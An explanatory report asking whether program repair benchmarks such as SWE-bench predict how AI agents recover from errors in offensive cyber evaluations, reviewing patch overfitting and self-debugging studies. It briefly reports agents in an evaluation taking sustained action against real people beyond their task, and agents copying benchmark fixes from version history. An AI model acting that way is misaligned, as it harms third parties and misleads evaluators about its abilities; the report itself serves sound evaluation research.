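# Do program repair benchmarks predict how well AI agents recover from errors in offensive cyber operations?

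## What is being predicted, and from what

Program repair benchmarks test whether an AI model can fix faulty code. Offensive cyber evaluations test whether an AI agent can break into a computer system, nearly always a simulated one that researchers have set up. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result. Agents make mistakes in both kinds of test. In a long attack, some step will probably fail, and the agent then either finds a way to continue or stops short of the goal. Repair benchmarks are public and comparatively cheap to run, and fixing faulty code seems to take the same skill as recovering from a failed step. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how "recover" and "predict" are defined.

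### A patch and a flag

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program skips 29 February in leap years. A developer finds the faulty line, writes a change to it, called a patch, and runs tests that compare the program's answers for known dates with the correct ones. A test that used to fail now passes, and the others still pass. In automatic program repair, software writes the patch to remove a known fault, and the test results determine whether it counts as a success. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) divides the work into locating the fault, generating a patch and validating it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests, follows the same pattern.

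A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise that a player solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. Parsons' *Leveling Up Your Cyber Skills* (2020), a guide for people who want to host such a contest, gives a very easy example in which the player sees a row of hexadecimal numbers that encode text and converts them into letters. (The numbers 66 6c 61 67 spell "flag".) Harder challenges require the player to exploit a weakness in a program or website to get the string, but grading is still simple. In the set-up that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes, an agent may submit up to three answers, and an answer is correct only if it matches the reference flag.

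A check is anything that shows the agent or the grader that a step or task has succeeded. Test suites and flags are both checks. Both kinds of test also need a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of CTF challenges for agents, the model picks an action, the harness executes it, and the observation goes into the agent's memory before the next action. A trace is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one run.

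CTF challenges mostly test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has a range with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

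### The parts of a recovery

Recovery means reaching the goal, or returning to a productive path, after an error in the same run. An agent that fails and then succeeds in a new run has shown persistence or luck rather than recovery.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied errors in 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop applications. One of their examples, though unrelated to security, shows how an agent recovers from an error. While looking for a flight, the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" into it. It recognises the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search.

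To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it, find its cause, choose a remedy and check that the remedy worked. An error is easy to notice when a program crashes and prints a message, but much harder when a command runs normally and returns a wrong result. *DUDA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse city data, found that runtime errors could guide recovery while invalid results might go unnoticed, and that extra turns alone did not ensure success. Finding the cause is also hard because one symptom can have several causes, and an agent that picks the wrong one will try to fix something that works.

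An agent can choose between two remedies. Local correction fixes the step that failed while keeping the approach, as the flight-booking agent did. A change of plan replaces the approach with another, such as giving up on that airline's site and looking for the flight elsewhere. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional tasks, matches local defects with local repairs and changed prerequisites with revised plans. This rule is sensible, but it helps only an agent that has diagnosed its situation correctly. After either remedy, the agent has to check the result, or it may base its next steps on a repair that failed.

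These four parts are a way of analysing recovery, and a trace will not always show all of them. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents recovered from 725 errors. In 172 of those cases, the agent carried on without visibly recognising the error, and the problem went away.

The recovery rate can be measured as the share of errors from which the agent recovers, or as the share of runs containing an error from which it recovers, and the two can differ greatly. An agent that makes ten errors in a single run and fixes all but the last has a recovery rate of 90% by error and 0% by run. Fixing every error also doesn't guarantee success. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of the traces where they recovered from all their annotated errors.

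Program repair seems to involve some of the four parts of recovery. Locating a fault resembles finding the cause of an error, a patch resembles a local correction, and validation is a check. This overlap is the best reason to expect repair scores to carry some information about recovery. But a repair agent does not have to notice the error, because someone has already filed a bug report. It also cannot work around the fault, because its task is to remove it. An agent attacking a network often has other options when one route fails, since another route may lead to the same place.

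The fault in a repair task is also one that someone else introduced. Self-debugging, in which a model revises its own code after seeing an error message, a failed test or its own critique, is closer to recovery in this respect. An agent working on a repair benchmark may well debug its own first attempt at a patch, but the benchmark's score does not record these recoveries.

### How far an operation is from a repair task

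A repair agent can find the cause of a bug largely by reading the program's code. SWE-bench, for example, supplies the complete codebase along with the issue report. An attacker typically sees a system from the outside and has to infer what is happening inside it by forming guesses and testing them against the system's behaviour, although some CTF challenges, including some in Cybench, come with source files.

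The feedback also differs. A failed software test usually points to a particular function and shows the expected result next to the actual one. In a cyber operation, a server that does not reply may be switched off, overloaded, at another address, or behind a firewall that silently discards the agent's messages, and the agent may not be able to tell which. A flag confirms success at the end of a challenge but gives no help before then.

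A repair agent can undo an edit completely and start again from the original code. But if an agent locks an account during an operation by failing too many logins, the account stays locked, and the agent must continue in a system that its own actions have altered. *CyScenarioBench*, a private suite of simulated attacks from Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for AI developers, is meant to test recovery from inconsistencies of this sort, among other abilities. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or resolve errors they caused.

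Finally, a network may have monitoring software and staff who respond to an intruder's actions, so that a clumsy first attempt makes the second one harder. Someone repairing a codebase faces no such opposition. Irregular's simulated environments contain monitoring tools that react, but the ranges on which AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert.

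How similar program repair is to an offensive task depends on the offensive test. A CTF challenge with source files, a fresh copy of the target for every attempt and no defender is fairly similar to a repair task, but attacking a defended network is very different. A result that holds for such a CTF challenge may therefore not hold for a defended network.

### Why the final score is not enough

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks or runs that end in success. To see what that number leaves out, let e be the share of runs with an error and let r be the recovery rate, counted by run: the share of those runs that still reach the goal. Assume that error-free runs always succeed. Then

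success = (1 − e) + e × r

Agent A makes an error in half its runs and recovers in 60% of them, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. Agent B makes an error in only a fifth of its runs but never recovers, so its score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0, which is also 80%. A leaderboard would rank them equally. If both faced a harder target, on which 90% of runs contain an error, and their recovery rates stayed the same, agent A would succeed 64% of the time and agent B 10%.

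Solving the formula for r gives r = 1 − (1 − success) / e. If we know only that an agent scored 80%, e could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and r anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The score alone therefore gives only an upper bound on the recovery rate.

Task length also changes what a test measures. If every step carries an independent 5% chance of an error, about 14% of three-step runs will contain at least one error, against about 81% of 32-step runs. As this share, e, approaches 1, the success rate approaches the recovery rate, r. A long operation is therefore close to a test of recovery, whereas an agent can score well on short tasks mainly by getting them right first time. This arithmetic is idealised, because real errors are not independent, a run with five errors is harder to save than a run with one, and an agent can exhaust its budget without making an observable error. These complications don't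 make it easier to estimate r from the final score.

Repeated attempts also make it harder to measure how well an agent recovers from errors. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If agent B never recovers from an error but succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Starting over is a good way to produce a patch, but a failed first attempt against a live network may rule out a second. Evaluators have to read the traces to separate an agent's error rate from its recovery rate.

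### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is how well a score on one test predicts performance on something else of interest. For example, a hiring test has predictive validity if people who score higher on it later do the job better. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined the predictive validity of commonsense benchmarks. It compared 23 models' scores on four of these benchmarks with their scores on eight other tasks that should require similar abilities, using rank correlations, which measure from −1 to 1 how similarly two tests rank the same models. After controlling for model size and performance on unrelated tests, it found that the benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only a narrow subset of the eight tasks. If commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other commonsense tasks this unevenly, we shouldn't assume that program repair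 scores predict how well agents recover from errors in offensive cyber operations.

The claim that repair scores predict recovery in offensive operations could mean that models that are better at repair also recover better during an attack. A high rank correlation would support this claim, but it could also reflect general ability, since larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. The correlation would point to a shared skill only if repair scores predicted recovery better than scores on an unrelated test, such as a history quiz, did. Similar formats can also inflate the correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found cases in which tests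 with a common design correlated more strongly than tests of a common concept. Repair tasks and CTF challenges are alike in that both end with an automatic pass-or-fail verdict.

A second possible claim is that when repair scores rise from one generation of models to the next, recovery improves too. Even if both rise for years, changes in one may not give useful warning of changes in the other. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest range to date, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A repair benchmark would have given early warning of that jump only if its scores had changed in some distinctive way beforehand, which could hardly have happened on a benchmark where models were already near the maximum.

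The strongest claim is that repair results predict whether an agent will repeat a failed step, correct it, change its plan or give up after an error in a cyber operation. Even a strong correlation between final scores on the two kinds of task cannot establish this, because two agents can get the same score but respond to errors in opposite ways. The evidence would have to come from step-by-step traces of agents on both kinds of task.

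Each of these claims needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more generally that researchers draw various inferences from a benchmark score, and that the conditions for validity must connect the score to the intended interpretation. For example, repair scores could rank ten models perfectly by how well they recover from errors without showing whether the best model recovers from most of its errors or hardly any.

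Evaluators have practical reasons to want a stand-in for offensive cyber evaluations. Dangerous-capability evaluations, including offensive cyber ones, test whether a model could do serious harm, and developers and governments use them in decisions on release and safeguards. The offensive cyber ones can take a lot of compute. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for a single attempt at its 32-step range. These evaluations can also go wrong in ways that repair benchmarks ordinarily do not. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its evaluation work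 only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

How accurately repair scores must predict recovery depends on how they are used. An evaluator deciding which models to put through the expensive recovery test first could manage with a rough ranking. One who wants to skip that test needs much more accurate predictions, because a model that is poor at repair but good at recovery would go unexamined.

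## What a passing patch shows: SWE-bench and earlier repair benchmarks

Automatic program repair is older than language models, and its early history shows how little a passing test can prove. GenProg, the best-known early system, searched for patches by imitating evolution. It first edited a faulty program by randomly deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the same program. It then tested the edited versions, kept the edits that did best, combined and altered them, and repeated this until a version passed every test or time ran out. In 2012, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, for $7.32 of rented computing per repair.

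Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and concluded that GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Part of the gap came from careless grading, as some test scripts checked only that the program had exited normally and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the tests. Most of the patches that did give the right output were no better, since 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed three bugs, one more than GenProg.

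### How a wrong patch passes

Researchers soon found the same problem in Java programs with more modern tests. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) collected 357 real bugs from five Java projects, each with at least one test that exposes the bug. (The current version, 3.0.1, has 854.) *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) tested three repair systems on 224 of the original bugs. The systems produced 84 patches that passed every test, covering 47 bugs. The researchers read all 84 patches and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, but could not decide about the other 12.

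For example, one bug was in a mathematics library function that should draw a given number of random items and return them in a list. The function crashed whenever it drew an item of a type that the list could not hold. The developers fixed it by making a list that can hold any type. Two of the repair systems instead disabled the line that puts items into the list. This stopped the crash, but the function now returned a list of the right length whose slots were all empty. The test that had exposed the bug asked for one item and checked only that the list had length one, so it passed, as did all the other tests.

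*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) defines an overfitting patch as one that passes all the developers' tests but is not a good general solution to the bug. Overfitting happens because tests cover only some of what a program should do, so a search for any patch that passes them will find patches that are wrong where the tests don't check. A patch may delete untested behaviour or fit only the test's own data. For example, if the failing test uses a 2×2 matrix, the patch may work only for 2×2 matrices.

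In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured overfitting by giving the repair system one set of tests and keeping back a second, independently written set. They used 956 faulty versions of small programs that students had submitted as homework. They examined only patches that passed every test used in the repair, and the median GenProg patch passed 83.3% of the second set. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, so the problem is not limited to blind search.

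Language models seem to have lowered the share of passing patches that are incorrect, but not to zero. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) reports that D4C, a repair system that uses a language model, produced 210 patches that passed their tests, of which 30 were incorrect. That is 14%, against at least 73% in Martinez and colleagues' sample, although the two studies used different tools and different sets of bugs. Weak tests also matter for recovery, because an agent that checks its own work with one may conclude that it has recovered from an error when it has only hidden the symptom.

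### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench hides the tests from the repair system, which could see them in the old set-up. Each task comes from a change, accepted by the maintainers of a popular Python project, that resolved a reported issue and added or altered tests. Brand and Denain (2025) describe the procedure in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the change, but not the developers' fix or the tests that came with it. When the model has finished editing, the evaluator applies its patch and runs two sets of tests, those that failed because of the bug and those that already passed. The patched code must pass every test in both sets.

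Hiding the tests makes it harder to overfit to them. An agent also has to find out for itself whether its patch works, by running the project's existing tests or writing new ones, which makes SWE-bench a better test of noticing errors than the older benchmarks. However, hidden tests may require details that the issue leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the bug properly but calls its function something else fails.

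SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove tasks like that. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500, all in Python and drawn from 12 projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the work to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that framework, a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided counted towards its risk level for autonomy. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a later and harder set, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

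Most tasks in Verified are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. The developers' fixes for the under-15-minute tasks changed five lines on average. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain conclude that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can navigate a familiar Python codebase and fix a small, clearly described problem.

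Brand and Denain also estimated how many tasks are invalid, meaning that the issue is too unclear or the tests too restrictive for a fair attempt. The five best submissions at the time had all failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying the same proportion to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved gives 10%. They therefore estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks are invalid.

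OpenAI's later audit suggests that this figure was too low. Its engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among those not audited.

### Scores near the ceiling

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks. If about 82 tasks have flaws that make them extremely hard or impossible to pass fairly, a better model has very little room to score higher.

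Some passes may also reflect contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this, and all three could reproduce the developers' fix, or details of the task text, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that was not requested in the issue but was introduced in a later release of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro. Epoch AI still runs Verified, on 484 of the 500 tasks, but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

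Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose even faster. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, the best pass rate on the public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited these tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

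By OpenAI's figures, 30% of the tasks are broken, yet a model passed 80.3%. It must therefore have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests probably explain part of this. In 9.4% of tasks, the problem OpenAI's human reviewers picked most often was low test coverage, which could let an incomplete fix pass, although its automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Qi and colleagues had described this problem, known as patch overfitting, a decade before the benchmark was built.

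Copying may account for some of the rest. A project's version history can contain the fix that the task asks for, and an agent with a command line can look it up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents doing this, and CAIS now hides the history and blocks access to the site that hosts the code. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copying makes the benchmark a worse measure of recovery for the same reason memory does, since a model that already has the answer may never make an error that it needs to recover from.

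### The attempts before the patch

An agent in Epoch AI's harness can write a patch, see a test fail and try something else many times before it submits. The grade does not record these attempts, so evidence of recovery has to come from the traces.

*SWE-agent* (2024), the best-known early harness for *SWE-bench*, classifies the failures in its agent's traces. One category, "Failed Edit Recovery", covers agents that make one failing edit after another, and another covers agents that give up too soon. More often, the agent produced a patch that did not fix the issue or was too specific, which accounted for 52.0% of unresolved tasks. *SWE-Next* (2026), a newer collection of tasks of the same type, shows a similar pattern. In 86.0% of failed runs the agent had run at least one test command, yet 75.7% of the failures were patches on which one of the grading tests still failed. Most of these agents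 checked their work in some way, but either their checks missed the fault or they could not correct what the checks revealed. The totals do not separate these two possibilities.

The length of a run is limited evidence about recovery, because harder tasks take longer whether or not the agent solves them, and agents fail more often on harder tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the version. Task difficulty could explain this gap, so it does not show that more effort rarely helps an agent in trouble. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing runs on 416 tasks that some of its 19 agents solved and others did not. On the same task, the successful agents took 10.0% more steps on average. Strong agents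 also spent 35 to 37% of their steps on validation, compared with 12 to 19% for weak ones.

The most direct count of recoveries comes from Terminal-Bench, a related benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks on a command line, such as configuring a shared folder or publishing a website. Like SWE-bench, it grades only the final state. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 complete runs on 89 of these tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs.

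Their counts also allow a rough estimate of how often agents recovered in runs that contained an error. About 433 successful runs contained one. All 1,184 failed runs did too, because the annotators identified the error that decided the outcome in each. The agents therefore recovered in 433 of 1,617 runs with an error, or 27%. Only about a tenth of all runs were free of errors, so the overall success rate, 34%, is not far above the recovery rate, and the benchmark's final score largely measures recovery, at least with these models.

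The two groups differed mostly in how they responded to signs of an error. Such signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents acted on at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. The comparison is retrospective, and the failed runs probably include more of the hard tasks, so this large gap does not prove that responding to errors caused the success.

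In some failed runs, the agent had little to respond to. In one, an agent tried to move into a project's folder, and the command failed without printing a message. The agent assumed it had worked and spent 17 steps building an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to save its work. Across the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign at around step 16.

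Other agents knew that something was wrong but misidentified the problem. In 24% of failed runs, agents mainly tried to repair the wrong problem after recovery had become impossible, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In another 15%, they mainly repeated the approach that had already failed. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts.

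### How far the score reflects recovery

SWE-bench arguably tests recovery. The agent works in a real codebase, gets real error messages and has to decide when a patch is good enough. On tasks that some agents solve and others fail, the successful agents do more work, and the stronger agents do more checking. If coding agents on SWE-bench behave at all like those on Terminal-Bench, then in many solved tasks the agent noticed and corrected a failed attempt. A model that could not do this would have trouble scoring well on the harder tasks.

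Recovery therefore plausibly contributes to the score, but how much could vary greatly between models. *Beyond Resolution Rates* includes an agent, Trae running a Doubao model, that resolved 78% of its tasks with almost no validation, apparently because the model tends to write correct patches without testing them. Its score is very weak evidence of how it would behave after a failure. Verified consists mostly of small tasks, and other models could also score well on them by getting the patch right the first time.

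A patch can also pass the tests despite a flawed process. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes AgentLens, a tool that scores traces to expose such patches. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug but happens to submit a passing patch gets full credit, although the same habit would hurt it wherever a wrong diagnosis has consequences.

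The score also depends on the harness as well as the model. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 mini on Pro, the model passed 38.3% of the tasks in a plain command-line harness and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex. Brand and Denain found differences of similar size on Verified, and note that some harnesses check for runtime errors or generate several solutions and choose among them. Part of what looks like the model recovering from its mistakes may therefore be the harness catching them. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers have to control the information it receives after a failure, as they do in experiments on self-debugging.

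## What happens when a model sees its own error: self-debugging experiments

In self-debugging, a model writes a program, the harness runs it, and the model revises it if it fails. This repeats until the program passes or the attempts run out. Depending on the experiment, the model sees a bare notice that the program is wrong, an error message, the details of a failed test, or only its own code. A later attempt may succeed because the feedback was informative, because the model diagnosed the fault well, or simply because it had another try.

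The cause matters for prediction because a model attacking a network may get neither informative feedback nor another try. A model that depends on either could do much worse there than in a coding test.

### The first experiments

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed models a few worked examples of debugging and then let them revise their own programs up to ten times. One of the examples is a database query that should list customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first query returns customers with either kind of order. The model explains the query in plain language, finds that it doesn't match the question, and changes it to require a single order with both statuses, but no order can have both, so the result is empty. The second revision finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those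 in both.

The clearest results came from translating 560 functions from C++ into Python, with ten tests for each. GPT-4 translated 77.3% correctly on its first attempt. Revision raised the score to 80.9% when GPT-4 was told only that a translation had failed, to 88.8% when it also saw the test results, and to 90.4% when it also explained its code. When no tests were run and GPT-4 had to judge its own work, its best score was 78.4%.

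*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could review and correct their own answers without outside information, using reasoning questions instead of code. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model could no longer replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Of the four parts of recovery, these models failed at noticing whether there was an error.

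Feedback can also appear to help because it supplies information that the original instructions left out. Huang and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-correction had raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt had not clearly required the text to include all of them. When they added that instruction, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

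*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann et al., 2026) found a similar effect in a code-writing tool. The first revision increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% on average when the tool showed the model the tests at the start, and almost tenfold when the model saw test results only after failing. Most of the larger gain came from learning what the program had to do, so it is little evidence of debugging skill.

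### Fresh attempts at the same cost

Another try can succeed by luck, so a fair test compares revision with fresh attempts at the same cost. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 30% of single attempts (p = 0.3), the chance that at least one of three independent attempts (k = 3) succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66%. A loop with one first attempt and two revisions therefore has to beat 66%, not 30%, to show that revising works better than starting over. A loop that reaches 60% has doubled the single-attempt score but still does worse than three fresh attempts.

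This calculation applies to a single task. A benchmark with an average p of 0.3 might have p = 0.6 on half its tasks and p = 0 on the rest. Three fresh attempts would then succeed on only 47% of the tasks. Researchers cannot calculate the fresh-attempt score from the average, so they have to measure it directly.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared self-repair with fresh attempts at the same total number of programs, counting both first drafts and revisions. They tested GPT-4 on programming problems up to competition level. With ten drafts and one revision of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. With two drafts and ten revisions of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Their explanation is that revision works best on a draft that is already close to correct, and having more drafts makes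 it likelier that one of them is.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used a placebo to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of an extra attempt. After a failure, the model got one of several prompts: the original task again, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong (the placebo), or the failed program with the actual test result. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at first. With up to eight retries, it reached 68.8% with real feedback, 68.8% with the placebo, and 74.9% with fresh attempts.

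Verma attributes the harm from revision to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh. The harm shrank as first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters revision and fresh attempts no longer differed significantly.

Stronger models benefit somewhat more from revising their code after seeing an error. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to five attempts with error messages against five fresh attempts on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with fresh attempts (79.9%) than with revision (76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B solved more with revision (93.3% against 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout, while Qwen3 32B did equally well with both. These differences amount to a few problems each, and the fresh attempts were also sampled more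 randomly.

Arimbur also found that revision used fewer tokens than fresh attempts, but revision stopped at the first success, while the fresh-attempt method always generated five programs per problem. When Verma let both methods stop early, fresh attempts used fewer tokens. The 2023 warning to compare methods at equal token use therefore still applies, although which method does better depends on the model.

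### Feedback and diagnosis

The same feedback helps a model more if the model can interpret it. In the C++ translation test, showing the test results instead of only a notice of failure raised GPT-4's score by 7.9 points and GPT-3.5's by just 1.1, although GPT-3.5 had less room to improve. Verma's small models showed no measurable gain. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) replicated an earlier study and again found that test results led to more repairs than other kinds of feedback, but a simple notice remained competitive.

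Olausson and colleagues tested diagnosis separately from repair. They took 40 faulty programs written by GPT-4 and collected explanations of the faults from GPT-4 and from 16 human programmers. GPT-4 then wrote repairs based on each set of explanations. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. The relative gap was widest on competition problems, at 3.7% against 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans, and GPT-4 never expressed uncertainty. GPT-4 wrote all the repairs, so it could evidently fix many faults that it could not diagnose itself.

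Some errors need very little diagnosis. Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program refers to something that does not exist and the error message identifies what is missing. On HumanEval, they repaired about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives a wrong answer that doesn't show where the fault is.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, tried to fill that gap by annotating the relevant lines of code with the values each variable had taken during the failed run. They tested four Qwen2.5 models on tasks that an ordinary loop had failed to solve in five revisions. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, a new loop with these values solved 299 of 1,014 such cases, or 29.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 26.7%.) The same number of fresh attempts solved 227, or 22.4%. The advantage was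 largest for the 72-billion-parameter model, which solved 58 cases with the values and 34 without them.

More information did not always help. Showing the values for every failing test, instead of only the first, reduced the total from 299 to 261. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 cases and the loop with values solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that values would help with slips, such as a wrong condition, but not with a wrong algorithm, because the values would then only show the wrong algorithm running as written. In recovery terms, this feedback supports local correction much better than a change of plan.

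### Later rounds

Nearly every study finds that the first revisions help the most. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that most successful debugging ended within three rounds. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two revisions produced 76 to 95% of the total gain. Kiecker and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions in several tools for writing code, writing tests and translating programs, and the first three or four accounted for most of the improvement. How the improvement was spread across revisions depended more on the tool than on the model.

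Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with the formula

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46, so it halves about every 1.5 attempts. They fitted this curve to results from 18 models on HumanEval. The fit was good for most of them but poor for GPT-4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem too quickly to give a curve at all.

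The number of tasks solved per round can fall even if a model isn't getting worse at debugging, because fewer tasks remain. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the model would solve 30% of all tasks in the first round, 21% in the second and 14.7% in the third. The remaining tasks also tend to be harder.

Restarts provide better evidence that models get stuck. Adnan and Kuhn kept the budget at six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, leaving only the original problem. They tested two restart points on each of nine models, and every model improved with at least one. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6% to 82.3%. Choosing the better restart point afterwards overstates the benefit, and two models did slightly worse with the earlier restart, but most of the changes were improvements. Their later study supports this. Fresh attempts solved more than a fifth of the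 BigCodeBench cases that the ordinary loop had failed to solve, so the model was able to solve them but had probably been stuck on a bad first program.

### Newer agents

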